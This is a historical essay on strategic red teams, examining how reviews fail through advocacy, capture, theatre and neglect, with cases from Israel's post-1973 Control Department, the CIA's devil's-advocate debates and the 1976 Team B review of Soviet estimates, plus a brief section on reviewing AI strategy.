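# How strategic red teams fail, from Team B to reviews of AI strategy

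## What a strategic red team is and how it can fail

A strategic red team is a group that an organisation asks to challenge a plan, an estimate or a strategy. The colour comes from military maps and war games, which show friendly forces in blue and the enemy in red. A better-known kind of red team attacks a computer system or a building to find its weak points, and it can prove a weakness exists by exploiting it. Zenko's *Red Team*, a 2015 book on the practice in government and business, describes hackers who did this with Verizon's femtocells, miniature phone masts that improve reception indoors, and showed that they made it easy to steal data from people's phones. A strategic red team can only offer its judgement that a strategy is unsound, and readers who dislike that judgement can dismiss it as opinion.

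The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, makes the same distinction between teams that examine one product and teams that examine a whole enterprise in *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003). A product team's success can be seen in cost, time or quality. An enterprise team produces roadmaps that "cannot be conclusively proved before the fact", so its success may stay unknown for years while factions compete to sound more convincing. The report offers a modest remedy, which is for the team's leader and sponsor to spell out the consequences of failure, often an easier task than defining success. These views rest on the experience of senior people and the officials who briefed them. They did not measure whether organisations with red teams made better decisions than those without, and in the covering letter the chairman calls the Pentagon's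 own record with red teams "mixed at best".

Governments still use strategic red teams. Modern Civil Service (2023), a UK government blog, reported that SONAC, a unit in the Ministry of Defence, had run almost 40 formal red team exercises in two and a half years. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) uses the Iraq war to argue for red teaming. The Chilcot Inquiry found in 2016 that the government had presented its intelligence on Iraqi weapons with unjustified certainty, and the handbook says there is a "strong argument" that red teaming could have produced a sounder analysis. That may be right, but the argument assumes that ministers would have listened.

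### Terms

Writers use the term "red team" loosely. In *Red Team*, a review of Zenko's book of the same title, Cancian (2017) pointed out that Zenko counts simulations, break-in tests and alternative analysis as red teaming, whereas the common definition covers only attempts to see a problem as an adversary would. A strategic red team need not play an adversary. It also does not always belong to the organisation whose thinking it tests, although the Defense Science Board defined red teams that way. Legislatures and political leaders have ordered some of the best-known reviews to test somebody else's work.

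A red cell is a small standing unit inside a larger organisation that produces unconventional analysis or analysis from an adversary's point of view. The UK Ministry of Defence says people often confuse red cells with red teams, and it uses "red cell" only for a team that adopts the viewpoint of an adversary or an important stakeholder. That definition is too narrow for the most famous example, the Red Cell at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), whose founder wanted it to make senior officials uncomfortable.

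A devil's advocate is a person or office assigned to argue against the prevailing view, whether or not they believe the argument. The phrase comes from the Catholic Church, whose Promoter of the Faith had to write down every possible argument, even a slight one, against making a candidate a saint. No important act in the process was valid without his presence (Burtsell, 1907, *Advocatus Diaboli*). Several promising causes for sainthood collapsed because nobody could answer his objections, according to Molinari's encyclopedia entry *Devil's Advocate*. Pope John Paul II ended the adversarial role in 1983, and few of its secular imitators have had comparable power to delay a decision. An authentic dissenter, by contrast, argues against the prevailing view because they hold the opposite one.

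Competitive analysis means giving the same evidence to two teams and comparing their conclusions. The most famous example is the Team B review of 1976, which set outside specialists against the analysts who wrote a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE). An NIE is the US intelligence agencies' joint formal judgement on a subject, in which dissenting agencies record their disagreement. In a similar exercise in 1998, a commission on the ballistic missile threat, which Congress created and Donald Rumsfeld chaired, reviewed the data that the intelligence agencies already had and reached different conclusions. The Defense Science Board thought that this commission had perhaps influenced the management of missile defence more than any other outside challenge. By then the Board was advising Rumsfeld as Secretary of Defense, so its praise deserves somewhat less weight.

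The sponsor is the person or body that orders, pays for and receives a review. The terms of reference are the written statement of what the reviewers may ask, see, conclude and publish.

### The stages of a review

Every review begins with a question, which the sponsor writes into the terms of reference. The Defense Science Board wanted these terms to be broad, but not so broad that the task becomes impossible. However, members of its task force said they had rarely received a clear statement of the objective when they served on red teams.

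Somebody then chooses the members, and somebody decides what evidence they may see. The right amount of access depends on the team's purpose. The US Missile Defense Agency once set up a team of British citizens, kept them away from the American engineers, and had them find out as much as they could about the missile defence system from foreign sources and unclassified American ones. Such limits make sense for a team that stands in for a foreign observer. The US Navy's long-running search for weaknesses in its missile submarines needed more access, and its reviewers could see the details of the programme they were testing.

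The fourth stage is the argument, in which members test the plan and its owners usually respond. The Board found most of the difficulty at this stage, where a team has to balance independence against contact with the plan's owners. If the team never talks to them, it misunderstands the plan and they dismiss it as another outside critic, but if it talks to them constantly, it may come to think as they do.

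When the team writes its report, it may be tempted to "fuzz the issue" where a clear sentence would embarrass someone senior. The Board listed leaks among the typical causes of failure, since decision-makers stop trusting a team that talks to outsiders. That is a problem for the sponsor. People outside the organisation have a different problem, because if the report isn't published, they can't tell whether its findings were devastating or mild.

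The last stage is the response, in which the sponsor changes the plan, rejects the criticism with reasons, or does nothing. A good process guarantees that the sponsor will seriously consider the criticism, though the Board added that the sponsor need not accept it.

### Four failures

Advocacy is the failure in which a sponsor chooses or instructs a team so that it argues for a conclusion the sponsor already holds. It begins with the choice of question and members, before anyone has looked at the evidence. The Defense Science Board came close to recommending it. The Board said a strong red team can matter most when a chief executive lacks the credibility to order a change or needs powerful subordinates to go along with one, and it approvingly described such teams as "articulate advocates for change". It also wanted the team to collect opposing views and set out alternatives, and it told sponsors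 who had revealed their own opinion to encourage disagreement. Even so, a team whose job is to win support for a chief executive's reform is working for a sponsor who has already chosen the conclusion.

An outsider can look for advocacy by comparing the sponsor's statements before the review with the assumptions in the terms of reference, and by reading what the members had published before their appointment. If all of them had already taken the sponsor's side, that is strong evidence of a stacked team, though its conclusion may still be correct. This test creates a problem for anyone who wants authentic dissenters, since the obvious way to find them is to recruit people with known opinions.

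Capture occurs when the body under review escapes adverse findings by controlling the question, the members, the evidence, the money or the publication. People confuse it with advocacy because both involve rigging a review, but they differ in who rigs it and against whom. A minister who hires sceptics to discredit a department he distrusts is using the team for advocacy, whereas a department that picks its own examiners and edits their report has captured them. The Defense Science Board used the word more loosely, for a team that loses its independence to the bureaucracy or gives it up unasked by trying to guess what the sponsor wants. Under the narrower definition, such guessing is capture only when the sponsor is also the body under review, as it usually is when a company commissions a review of itself.

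Capture can happen at any stage before the response, and it does not require a conspiracy. The Board gave the example of an engineer on a red team who must challenge the chief engineer, a man he has worked for and will work for again after the review. Outsiders can usually see who appointed and paid the members, who could edit the text, whether all of it was published, and where the members went next. These facts show that there was an opportunity for capture. Proving that capture happened requires the finding that was removed, which usually comes to light through a draft, a resignation or a leak. The Navy's submarine reviewers were less exposed to capture because they answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management who could order corrections. The Board credited this, along with steady funding, access and competent people, for the review programme's survival since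 the early 1970s. Most red teams do not survive, although survival is a weaker test of a red team than whether it was right.

An organisation is engaged in theatre when it stages a challenge that cannot change its decision. Sometimes the challenge comes too late. Cancian reports Zenko's warning that red teams do no good as cover for a decision that leaders have already made. Officials from the US military's Joint Forces Command told the Defense Science Board that they needed red teams earlier, before people had invested large sums of money, their egos and their careers in a concept. In other cases, the rules of the argument stage keep the challenger from winning. Organisations may drift towards theatre because harmless mechanisms meet less resistance. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio, 2023) quotes an internal US study of 1974 which found that intelligence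 managers generally preferred the forms of challenge "least likely to have a real impact". The outward signs of theatre are mostly dates and budgets, which show when the organisation committed itself and when the review began. Another sign is that the sponsor never named a result that would have changed the plan.

Neglect occurs at the response stage, when the sponsor disregards a sound challenge from the team. Even a concrete demonstration does not prevent it. In the early 1990s the American missile defence programme began asking small groups of young officers and recent engineering graduates, about half a dozen at a time, to defeat US defences without any classified information about them. They often built their countermeasures with commercial software and standard machine tools, and several of the devices worked in flight tests. After more than a dozen such projects, the Defense Science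 Board could not tell whether the effort had had much impact on the missile defence programme.

A sponsor neglects a red team's criticism when he gives no written reply, leaves the plan unchanged and gives no reason for doing so. A sponsor who answers the criticism and rejects it has not neglected it, even if he turns out to be wrong. It is harder to judge whether the criticism was sound, because often only a later disaster shows that a warning deserved attention. People also remember ignored warnings that came true far better than those that did not, so any list of famous cases of neglect makes red teams look wiser than they are.

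One case can show several failures. In May 1942 the headquarters of Japan's Combined Fleet spent four days on war games to test its plans for Midway and beyond. The games were captured, because the headquarters was examining its own plan and the commanders who took part barely knew the plan and followed the lead of its staff. They were also theatre, because Rear Admiral Ugaki, who presided, set aside the umpires' rulings when they went against the Japanese side. The third failure was neglect. When someone asked what the carrier force would do if enemy carriers appeared on its flank, the answer was vague and nobody prepared for the possibility, which is what happened at Midway. The Defense Science Board took the story from a single book by Mitsuo Fuchida and Masatake Okumiya, published in 1955, when the outcome was well known, so the close match between the flank question and the battle calls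 for a little caution. Many officers also left the games unhappy with the plan but kept their doubts to themselves.

### Why AI strategy raises the question

An AI strategy is a plan by a company, a government or a research group for developing, controlling or governing advanced AI. Engineers can test an existing AI model by attacking it, much as they would a network, but a strategy concerns events that have not happened, such as how unbuilt systems will behave and how rivals and governments will react to them. The Defense Science Board thought red teams were particularly useful where an organisation has little opportunity to test things, and gave the nuclear weapons stockpile as its example. Weapons scientists can consult records of past detonations, but the planners of an AI transition have nothing comparable, so a bad plan and a bad critique of it can both go unrefuted for years. Choosing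 members is also harder. The Board thought that ideal members for an enterprise red team most likely do not exist, even in industries as old as steel. In AI, many of the people who know the subject well work for the developers, depend on the same funders, or have already taken a public position on the plans. Many of those without such ties have never seen the systems or the internal documents up close. A sponsor may have to choose between competent reviewers with a stake in the answer and independent reviewers whom the plan's owners can dismiss as ignorant.

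## 1973–1975: the office Israel created and the one Washington did not

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, and neither Israel's intelligence services nor America's had given a clear warning. Israel and the United States then both considered appointing a permanent devil's advocate. Israeli military intelligence created an office for the job that lasted for decades. Officials in Washington discussed the idea for sixteen months and then let it lapse.

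### The surprise of October 1973

Before the war, the Directorate of Military Intelligence assessed Arab intentions for the whole Israeli government. Its analysts believed that Egypt would not fight until it had aircraft able to strike Israel's air bases, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Kaplan (2017) writes in *How Israeli Intelligence Failures Led to a "Devil's Advocate" Role* that this belief, known as the Concept, had captivated the military establishment.

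American analysts reached much the same conclusion and explained away the evidence against it. They knew that Syria was massing troops near the Golan Heights and that Egypt had been exercising its forces since late September. On 3 October a CIA report passed on a Syrian officer's explanation that his army was moving up because it feared an Israeli attack. The next day the agencies' joint watch report called a major war unlikely. The CIA's bulletin for 6 October, the day the war began, said an attack made little sense for Egypt and would be suicidal for Syria's president.

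At least one senior Israeli officer reached a different conclusion. Oren (2022), in *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?*, recounts that the director of naval intelligence noticed unusual movements by Egyptian ships on the eve of the war and, with the navy commander's approval, warned the fleet to expect an attack. He was right, but naval intelligence was a junior service without access to all the national sources. The Directorate's head office wrote the national assessment that ministers used, and he had no standing to challenge it.

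The government appointed a commission of inquiry under Shimon Agranat, the chief justice. The commission recommended removing several intelligence officers, including Eli Zeira, who ran the Directorate, and Arieh Shalev, his head of research. It also recommended that the Mossad and the Foreign Ministry produce their own assessments and that the prime minister have an intelligence adviser to oversee all the agencies. Yigael Yadin, a retired general and archaeologist who sat on the commission, had already proposed such an adviser in 1963. Every public commission that has studied the question since then has complained that Israeli analysis has too little variety, according to the Hoover Institution's *Who Should Provide Strategic Warning to Israel* (2025). That may show how hard the problem is to fix, though Yadin had already been recommending the same remedy for a decade when he helped diagnose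 the problem in 1974.

The post of adviser never became established. *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser 2007) explains that the agencies made it known they would isolate and paralyse anyone who got the job, and that prime ministers did not want a go-between. The post of critic inside military intelligence lasted, and it threatened the agencies much less than an adviser placed above them.

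An internal critic could not have fixed everything that went wrong in 1973. Zeira answered the commission by pointing out that Prime Minister Golda Meir had not told him about her secret diplomatic contacts with Washington and Cairo. A devil's advocate on his staff would presumably not have known about them either.

### The Control Department

The new office was called the Control Department, and many people knew it by the Aramaic phrase *Ipcha Mistabra*, roughly "the opposite is more likely". The fullest history of it is *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate"), a book by Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza (2023). Former heads of the office helped to write the book, and the serving intelligence chief supported its publication. Kuperwasser, who suggested corrections, had run the research division, whose work the office criticises, for five years until June 2006. Nearly everything known about the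 office's first decades therefore comes from people with a stake in its reputation.

The office was a small department within the Directorate. In the cases described below, its head was a colonel, one rank below the brigadier general who ran research and two below the major general who ran the Directorate. He had better access than his rank suggests. In 2006 his room was next to the intelligence chief's, and Kuperwasser reports that the department's memos went straight to the chief's office and to all major decision-makers. Neither the research division nor the intelligence chief could therefore keep a criticism from the people who relied on the division's assessments.

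The department regularly criticised the division's papers and could also choose its own subjects. It wrote about sudden changes for the worse even when the defence establishment thought them unlikely. Kuperwasser describes its staff as very experienced officers, and says the analysts respected them and seriously considered their conclusions.

Separately, any ordinary analyst could write a "different opinion" memo disputing their own department's conclusion, and superiors were not supposed to hold it against them. Analysts seldom wrote these memos. Kuperwasser suggests that the official assessment may already have reflected their views, but they may also have doubted the promise that they would not be punished for dissenting.

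The design had one obvious weakness, because the intelligence chief both sponsored the department and was responsible for the assessments it attacked. INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a 2024 review of the Hebrew book by Kobi Michael, describes four periods of ups and downs that partly reflected how much successive chiefs valued the department. Sternberg and his co-authors think it worked best when the chief trusted its head. This is only their impression, but it is plausible, and it implies that a chief could weaken the office without abolishing it. Attempts to set up similar bodies in the Mossad and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security service, failed.

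### The department's record to 2007

The book's case histories come from three participants in the events, Shmuel Even, Shlomo Kashi and Victor Israel, who warn that each story is one side's testimony. Their best-known case concerns southern Lebanon, where Israeli troops still held a strip of territory in the late 1990s and came under constant attack from Hezbollah, the Lebanese militant group backed by Iran. Military intelligence expected Hezbollah to extend its attacks into Israel if the troops withdrew without Syria's agreement.

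In March 1998 Even, who then headed the department, wrote a formal opposing paper, something the department did sparingly. He predicted that a withdrawal would significantly reduce attacks on Israel, at least for the next few years. He had no secret information to support this. He argued that Hezbollah, Syria and Lebanon had wanted Israel out for years and would not risk bringing its army back. He made the case again in May 1999. The Directorate's leaders rejected his papers after discussing them in a series of meetings.

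Ehud Barak's office received the papers more favorably after he became prime minister in 1999. His staff reported that the papers helped him deliberate, which was the purpose of letting the department send them without going through the intelligence chief. But Barak had taken office determined to leave Lebanon by July 2000, so the department may have given him arguments for a decision he had already made. Israel withdrew in May 2000, and attacks along the border fell. Yossi Baidatz, who later ran the research division, called this the department's greatest success.

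The department also got Lebanon wrong. In its 1999 paper, it stated flatly that Hezbollah would not act against the northern border after a withdrawal, but in October 2000 Hezbollah carried out a kidnapping in a disputed area there. Kashi, who took over the department in November 1999, had long believed that Hezbollah did not really want Israel to leave, because the occupation justified its existence. He had written that an Israeli departure might be the group's greatest failure. Hezbollah instead built up its arsenal and fought a war with Israel in 2006. Kashi's fellow department head, Even, had also expected calm, but for the opposite reason: he thought Hezbollah wanted Israel to leave.

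Kashi did better on Hezbollah's weapons. In April 2003 he was teaching naval intelligence officers to reason from hypotheses, and they chose as their example whether Hezbollah had weapons designed to hit Israeli ships. The accepted answer was no. Kashi asked whether Iran made shore-launched anti-ship missiles, which it did. He asked whether Iran would refuse them to a group it had already given rockets with a range of 250 kilometres. When he asked whether Hezbollah would turn them down, the class laughed. He then searched the databases and found several reports that Hezbollah had such missiles. Some of the reports pointed to the C-802.

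Kashi wrote to the navy's intelligence researchers the next day, with copies to the research division that Kuperwasser then headed, but nobody answered. On 14 July 2006 one of these missiles struck the Israeli warship *Hanit* and killed four of its crew. It then emerged that the naval researchers had drafted a reply in July 2003 but never sent it. In it they wrote that they knew of the reports and that Iran had no reason to give such an advanced missile to a terrorist group. This was a case of neglect, because Kashi never had the chance to respond to their argument. He bears some of the blame, since he reviewed the question every month for three years but never wrote to the navy again.

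The department contributed little in a third case, Israel's discovery in early 2007 that Syria was building a secret nuclear reactor. For years the research division had rated the nuclear threat from Syria close to zero, and a small group of its own nuclear analysts challenged that view despite scorn and opposition. They were authentic dissenters who knew the subject in detail. Their success is in tension with the Hebrew book's motto that without an institution of control there is no culture of control.

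Even and colleagues object to judging the department by how often it was right. If it were right more often than the research division, they argue, Israel should replace the division with it. They say the department costs so little that it needs to be right only a few times to be worth having, and they would judge it by whether it changes how analysts and commanders think. This is a fair defence of an office that exists to raise unlikely possibilities. But by their own account the department was much better at analysis than at persuasion. The Directorate rejected its Lebanon papers, and the navy ignored its missile letter.

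One explanation they offer is that people get used to warnings. If an office disagrees for a living, a busy commander learns little from its disagreement, even when the office has found something new. Michael's review adds that constant confrontation strained the department's relations with the research division, which could exclude it from the discussions where analysts formed their views. Sternberg and his co-authors acknowledge that many people, including heads of intelligence research bodies, doubt the mechanism's value. These complaints predate the department's decline and its warnings before the Hamas attack of October 2023.

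### Colby's challenge mechanism

William Colby had been director of central intelligence, the head of the CIA and of the wider intelligence community, for about a month when the war began. On 27 October 1973 he wrote to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that the agencies had failed to give a clear warning and needed "an automatic challenge or advocacy of variations to the consensus". In December his staff proposed a challenge mechanism outside the intelligence community. The covering memo predicted that everyone would want one and would quarrel over the details.

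General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for the intelligence community, started with small trials. In January 1974 one of his staff played devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts. Graham also suggested adding an annex with an "artificial" dissent, clearly labelled as such, to National Intelligence Estimates that had passed unanimously year after year. By November the staff had tried a devil's advocate three times, once on a paper about Soviet détente policy.

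Meanwhile, Colby's Product Review Division studied how to make the arrangement permanent, finishing in November 1974. It mainly interviewed current and former heads of analytic offices and the national intelligence officers, who were the senior officials in charge of the estimates. It reasoned that no mechanism would work without their cooperation. That was sensible, but it meant consulting the people whose work would be reviewed, and most of them opposed a formal arrangement.

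They had serious objections. Many thought that analysts should resolve disagreements while drafting, and that a separate critic would come in too late or delay papers the White House needed quickly. But in October 1973 the analysts and their colleagues had shared the mistaken belief. According to the study, a board of senior officials used to question every estimate, but it no longer existed, and analysts busy with daily reporting now did most of the drafting.

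Others said that playing the role pushes a person towards increasingly extreme positions, because everybody, including the advocate, knows that it is an act. A small example comes from Israel in early 2000, when the research division's northern desk had a captain write an opposing paper on Lebanon, arguing that Hezbollah would not carry out attacks after a withdrawal. When the intelligence chief asked what she really thought, she said that there would be a few attacks rather than peace and quiet. Her real opinion was more moderate than her paper and closer to what happened.

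The interviewees also worried about how readers would use contrary views. One national intelligence officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do, apart from worry, with a contrary view that the agencies had no reason to think correct. Israel already had an example of this problem. Oren writes that after Zeira's dismissal, his successor, Shlomo Gazit, gave the defence minister "18 options" for what Syria might do, so that nobody could accuse him of false optimism. A list that long gives a minister little to act on. However, Kissinger, the most important reader in Washington, had asked Colby for alternative interpretations in June 1973 and said he did not want consensus language.

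Richard Shryock, who ran the Product Review Division, addressed the worry about readers in a memo written shortly after the study. He argued that the challenger's main job was to help analysts notice what they had overlooked or unconsciously suppressed, not to give policymakers a second opinion. The challenger would need a fresh perspective more than deep knowledge. The risk is that analysts can ignore a critic whom nobody outside their organization hears, which is why the Israeli department's right to circulate its memos mattered.

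The study's options ranged from an occasional challenger, through a panel of three or four eminent people, to an office as large as the whole staff of national intelligence officers. The managers who preferred the options least likely to have a real impact may have been protecting themselves, or they may have believed that a powerful critic would do more harm than good. The interviews don't show which. Either way, a sponsor who lets the people under review choose their reviewer will probably get a weak one, so if he wants a strong one he has to impose it. That may have been easier in Israel, where the commission had called for the removal of some of the officials best placed to object.

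The most forceful critic was George Carver, who was in charge of the national intelligence officers. In February 1975 he sent General Samuel Wilson, Graham's successor, a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy". He wrote that majorities are sometimes wrong, but that it would be rash to assume they always are, and that such an assumption showed a disquieting lack of confidence in the analysts. This criticism was partly unfair, because one can test a majority view without presuming it false. Carver agreed that near-unanimous papers on vital interests needed special care, but he believed that his officers already had the job of encouraging debate and could provide that care without an elaborate new mechanism.

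Wilson proposed a compromise to Colby the same month. The national intelligence officers would make sure that papers represented minority views and would report the main disputes. A senior officer would serve as devil's advocate on an interagency paper if it was unusually important, its judgements were controversial, or a mistake would have very serious consequences. The advocate would follow the paper from start to finish and look for other dissenters. Where an error could do serious damage, he and the responsible intelligence officer would report in writing to Colby or to the board of agency heads.

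This would have given an advocate real work to do. But Wilson let Carver, the head of the national intelligence officers, decide when to appoint one. The December 1973 proposal for a mechanism outside the intelligence community had become an occasional appointment by the man whose officers produced the estimates. The arrangement was also better suited to long estimates than to the hurried bulletins and watch reports that had misjudged Egypt and Syria in the first days of October 1973.

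Colby seems never to have answered. The declassified files have yielded no decision by him and no sign that the agency heads discussed the matter again, although he may have let the national intelligence officers try parts of it informally. A 1977 CIA study of the estimates cited one in which a devil's advocate had proved very useful. Several people interviewed for the study wanted to reserve the technique for important questions with substantial uncertainty and debate. That condition would have excluded the judgement of October 1973, because the agencies had felt little doubt about it.

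## 1975–1976: how Team B's mandate and membership shaped its findings

While Colby's staff waited for his answer on a devil's advocate, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (PFIAB) was asking President Ford for a much stronger challenge to the estimates. The board consisted of about ten outsiders (executives, scientists, retired officers and former officials) who reviewed the intelligence agencies' work for the White House. Its campaign led to the competitive analysis of 1976. Government analysts, the A Team, wrote that year's National Intelligence Estimate on Soviet strategic forces as usual, while three outside groups, the B Teams, examined the evidence behind it. Two of the B Teams took technical questions. The third, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, took Soviet objectives and is the one people usually mean by "Team B".

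### The board's complaint

The board had already told President Nixon that it disputed a statement in the 1973 estimate of Soviet attack forces (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1974). On 8 August 1975 its chairman, retired admiral George W. Anderson Jr., handed President Ford a letter about the 1974 edition. *Letter to Mr. President from George W. Anderson Jr. Admiral USN (Ret.)* (Anderson, 1975) called the estimate "seriously misleading" and complacent. Anderson objected to its confident judgement that over the next ten years the Soviets were extremely unlikely to believe they could prevent devastating American retaliation. He thought the evidence was weak on the accuracy of Soviet land-based missiles, the safety of American missile submarines, and the ability of American bombers to get through Soviet air defences.

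Anderson mainly proposed that separate teams produce competing analyses of critical questions. He also suggested that the agencies give Ford two briefs, one making the best case that the country faced a serious problem and the other making the best case that it did not. The board gave the competing analyses the highest priority, and the idea of paired briefs got much less attention afterwards.

In September the White House sent Colby a draft directive for a trial on two subjects, anti-submarine warfare and missile accuracy. In *Possible Revisions in the NIE Process*, Colby (1975) replied in November that he could not see how an ad hoc group would produce a more thorough assessment than the whole intelligence community. He wrote that such a group could draw up vivid scenarios, but that intelligence officers also had to tell their readers which dangers were unlikely. He asked the board to read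 the new 1975 estimate before going further. The agency heads, whose own work the letter defended, endorsed it unanimously.

The board met the estimate's managers on 4 December. The *Memorandum for the Record*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, records that Howard Stoertz, the officer in charge of the estimate, never finished his briefing because two physicists on the board, Edward Teller and John Foster, interrupted him. Teller complained that one of the estimate's main conclusions conveyed "an insufficient degree of anxiety". Leo Cherne, who soon succeeded Anderson as chairman, could not believe that anyone would find the document tranquil. Another member, Robert Galvin, privately told one of the officials that it was excellent.

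Foster wanted the worst and best cases that the data would support. George Carver, the head of the national intelligence officers, answered that he could not give a policymaker only two extremes. Cherne sided with the physicists on this point because a mistake about nuclear weapons would have such grave consequences.

So the board was less united than the later controversy suggests. But it gave the matter to a committee of three chaired by Galvin, and the other two members, Teller and Foster, had been the estimate's harshest critics at the meeting.

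In April 1976 the committee renewed the request for a competing estimate. Carver responded in an internal CIA memo, *PFIAB Study* (1976), which quotes the committee's view that the correctness of a particular technical judgement was "less significant" than whether the document showed a busy decision-maker the range of threats. He suspected that some members wanted outsiders involved to make sure the estimate included every imaginable worst case, so that it could be used to argue for hedging against all of them. Carver was guessing at motives, and he had an interest in defending his own institution. But the sentence he quoted supports part of his complaint, since a paper that lists threats without saying how likely they are will always seem to call for more weapons.

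### The ground rules

George Bush, who had replaced Colby, agreed to the experiment. Carver had ridiculed the idea of a standing devil's advocate a year earlier, but he now advised his colleagues not to be defensive, and he drafted the rules himself. According to the Office of the Historian's *Intelligence and the Experiment in Competitive Analysis*, Carver met Galvin in Chicago on 12 May. Two weeks later he sent Bush a note asking for permission to send the board a letter for its chairman to sign and return. Bush wrote on the note, "Let her fly!! OK."

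An official of the body under review had therefore written most of the terms of reference, which is one of the usual ways a review is captured. His rules were nevertheless fairly good. Cherne's resulting *Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board* set out twelve of them. Bush would choose three issues in consultation with the president's national security adviser, then choose a B Team for each in consultation with Galvin's committee. Team members would need expert knowledge and security clearances, and could not be working on the estimate. The B Teams would have the same information as the A Team and finish their drafts at the same time.

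The teams would then exchange drafts and meet to defend their use of evidence before well-informed peers. The rules stated twice that these discussions were not meant to produce compromises. Afterwards the teams could revise their drafts, each side would comment in writing on the other's work, and the agency heads would discuss the papers and comments together. Bush would issue the estimate as usual and send the B Teams' papers to selected readers in a separate volume that included the A Team's analyses and comments. Finally, a panel of senior officials who used the estimates would judge the experiment.

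The stated purpose was to generate "possible alternative descriptions, explanations and judgments" from fragmentary evidence. The letter did not require the alternatives to be more alarming or the members to hold any particular opinion. But it left the board's committee a say in choosing the critics, and it named nobody to ensure that a team answered the question it was given.

The letter's list of possible issues included the accuracy of Soviet missiles and the quality of low-altitude air defences, both recognisable from Anderson's complaints. It also added Soviet strategic objectives, which had not been among his three areas or the two in the White House's draft directive. The dispute had originally been mostly about hardware.

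### Pipes's team at work

The team on objectives had five members and five advisers. Besides Pipes, they included Lieutenant General Daniel Graham, who had run the devil's advocate trials for Colby in 1974, and Paul Nitze, a former deputy secretary of defense. In the introduction to Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), they described themselves as "deliberately selected" from among experienced analysts "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies' consensus. Bush formally chose the team, but members of the board took an active part in the selection. Pipes also did some recruiting, and told the first meeting that he hoped to get Nitze.

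The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints the report's introduction but replaces this unusually frank sentence with an ellipsis. The text resumes with the team's assurance that "however" it had tried to look at the evidence objectively, so readers cannot tell what the "however" refers to.

The team first met on 18 August. Pipes handed out the board's letter and remarked that the board had given the team no fixed definition of its mandate, which was perhaps just as well. The minutes in the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) record that the members agreed their product would be a "lawyer's brief". They also agreed that the estimate rested on unwarranted assumptions, such as that the Soviet military effort was fundamentally defensive. Their reference library would not be ready until the following Monday. Several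 members had some basis for their judgment because they knew earlier estimates from government jobs, but the team had settled on its main criticism before the review had properly begun.

According to its December report, Team B was to look at the data and determine "whether a good case could be made" that Soviet objectives were more ambitious and more threatening than the estimates allowed. It is hard to see how such a team could have answered no, since capable people can make a good case for many propositions, including false ones, even when a good case also exists for the opposite. The report's summary then went well beyond the mandate by presenting the case as true. It declared that "all the evidence" pointed to an undeviating Soviet commitment to global hegemony, and that there was little reasonable doubt the Soviets sought the greatest possible strategic superiority.

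At the team's second meeting, Pipes gave it the additional task of criticising the methods behind the estimates. On 8 September he reported that Galvin approved of both purposes. The board and Bush had earlier agreed that the B Teams would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate, but Pipes's team spent much of its effort on previous estimates, with an annex that went back to 1962. Only about ten of the report's 55 pages set out the team's own account of Soviet objectives.

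Team B's members justified looking backwards by arguing that certain errors had survived several changes of drafters and that only a long record could expose them. They thought the most serious error was "mirror-imaging", the habit of attributing American motives to Soviet leaders. For instance, American officials regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, and the drafters had assumed that Soviet officials did too. This is a reasonable subject for a review, but the A Team had come to compare two readings of the current evidence and now had to answer for fourteen years of other people's work.

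The members had real disagreements. Graham told the third meeting that the Soviets were building forces to fight a war and got deterrence as a fringe benefit. General John Vogt replied that they would rather avoid war and make the United States reluctant to use its nuclear weapons. When Paul Wolfowitz, then at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, suggested that the Soviets might be hiding a particular missile capability, Major General Jasper Welch countered that they would gain little by it. But these disagreements concerned the form the threat took, and no one on record at these meetings argued that the existing estimates of the Soviet Union were about right.

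The team also had only twelve weeks, and several members could offer just a day or two a week. The team admitted in its report that the result had flaws. It planned to circulate a draft in late September, possibly to Teller and Foster, who sat on the committee that had asked for the review. The A Team would see the draft only after that.

### The confrontations and the leaks

After the first drafts, the two sides met formally three times. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), found that the agencies had sent relatively junior specialists to debate "prestigious and articulate" opponents. This mismatch harmed the review as well as humiliating the young analysts, though people usually tell only the story of the humiliation. The rules depended on each side defending its evidence before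 equals, and Pipes's team faced nobody of its own rank to find the weak points in its brief.

The team's report is dated 1 December 1976. The next day the members discussed how to get it to a larger audience. The CIA had refused to declassify it, and Pipes said he would appeal to the board. He also mentioned writing articles without classified information and using the Freedom of Information Act. Wolfowitz worried that selective leaks would distort the report and discredit the team.

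The story leaked, and on 26 December the *New York Times* described the team's sombre conclusions. *Declassified National Intelligence Estimates on the Soviet Union and International Communism* dates the official estimate to 21 December, five days earlier. Gil covered the academics' quarrel over the top-secret estimate for Harvard's student newspaper in *CIA Evaluation of Soviet Military Goals Causes Controversy Among Observers*. Bush and Cherne had both forbidden leaks, and the Senate committee never established who was responsible. It called the published versions garbled and one-sided, and rejected a press claim that Team B had turned the estimate "around 180 degrees".

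The last of the twelve rules might have produced a fairer public record. In mid-January 1977, according to the CIA's *Status of the A Team* (1977), the A Team was still writing its comments on Team B's report, and the panel of senior officials had not yet met to judge the experiment. Newspapers had already reported the result. Jimmy Carter became president that month and soon abolished the board.

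### Why the technical teams did better

All three B Teams had the same sponsor and rules and worked in the same months, and board members helped form each one. The Senate committee nevertheless found that the two technical teams had a "mutual give-and-take" with the government's analysts and clearly made a constructive contribution. The discussions with Pipes's team were more controversial and settled less.

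The technical teams seemed about as worried about the Soviet Union as the other team. When the teams compared findings on 9 September, Roland Herbst said his group thought Soviet missile guidance instruments were better than the estimate indicated. James Drake, from the air defence team, thought Soviet defences could probably reduce an American bomber force to 10 or 15 per cent of its original size. Worry about the threat therefore doesn't explain why the other team failed to have a useful discussion.

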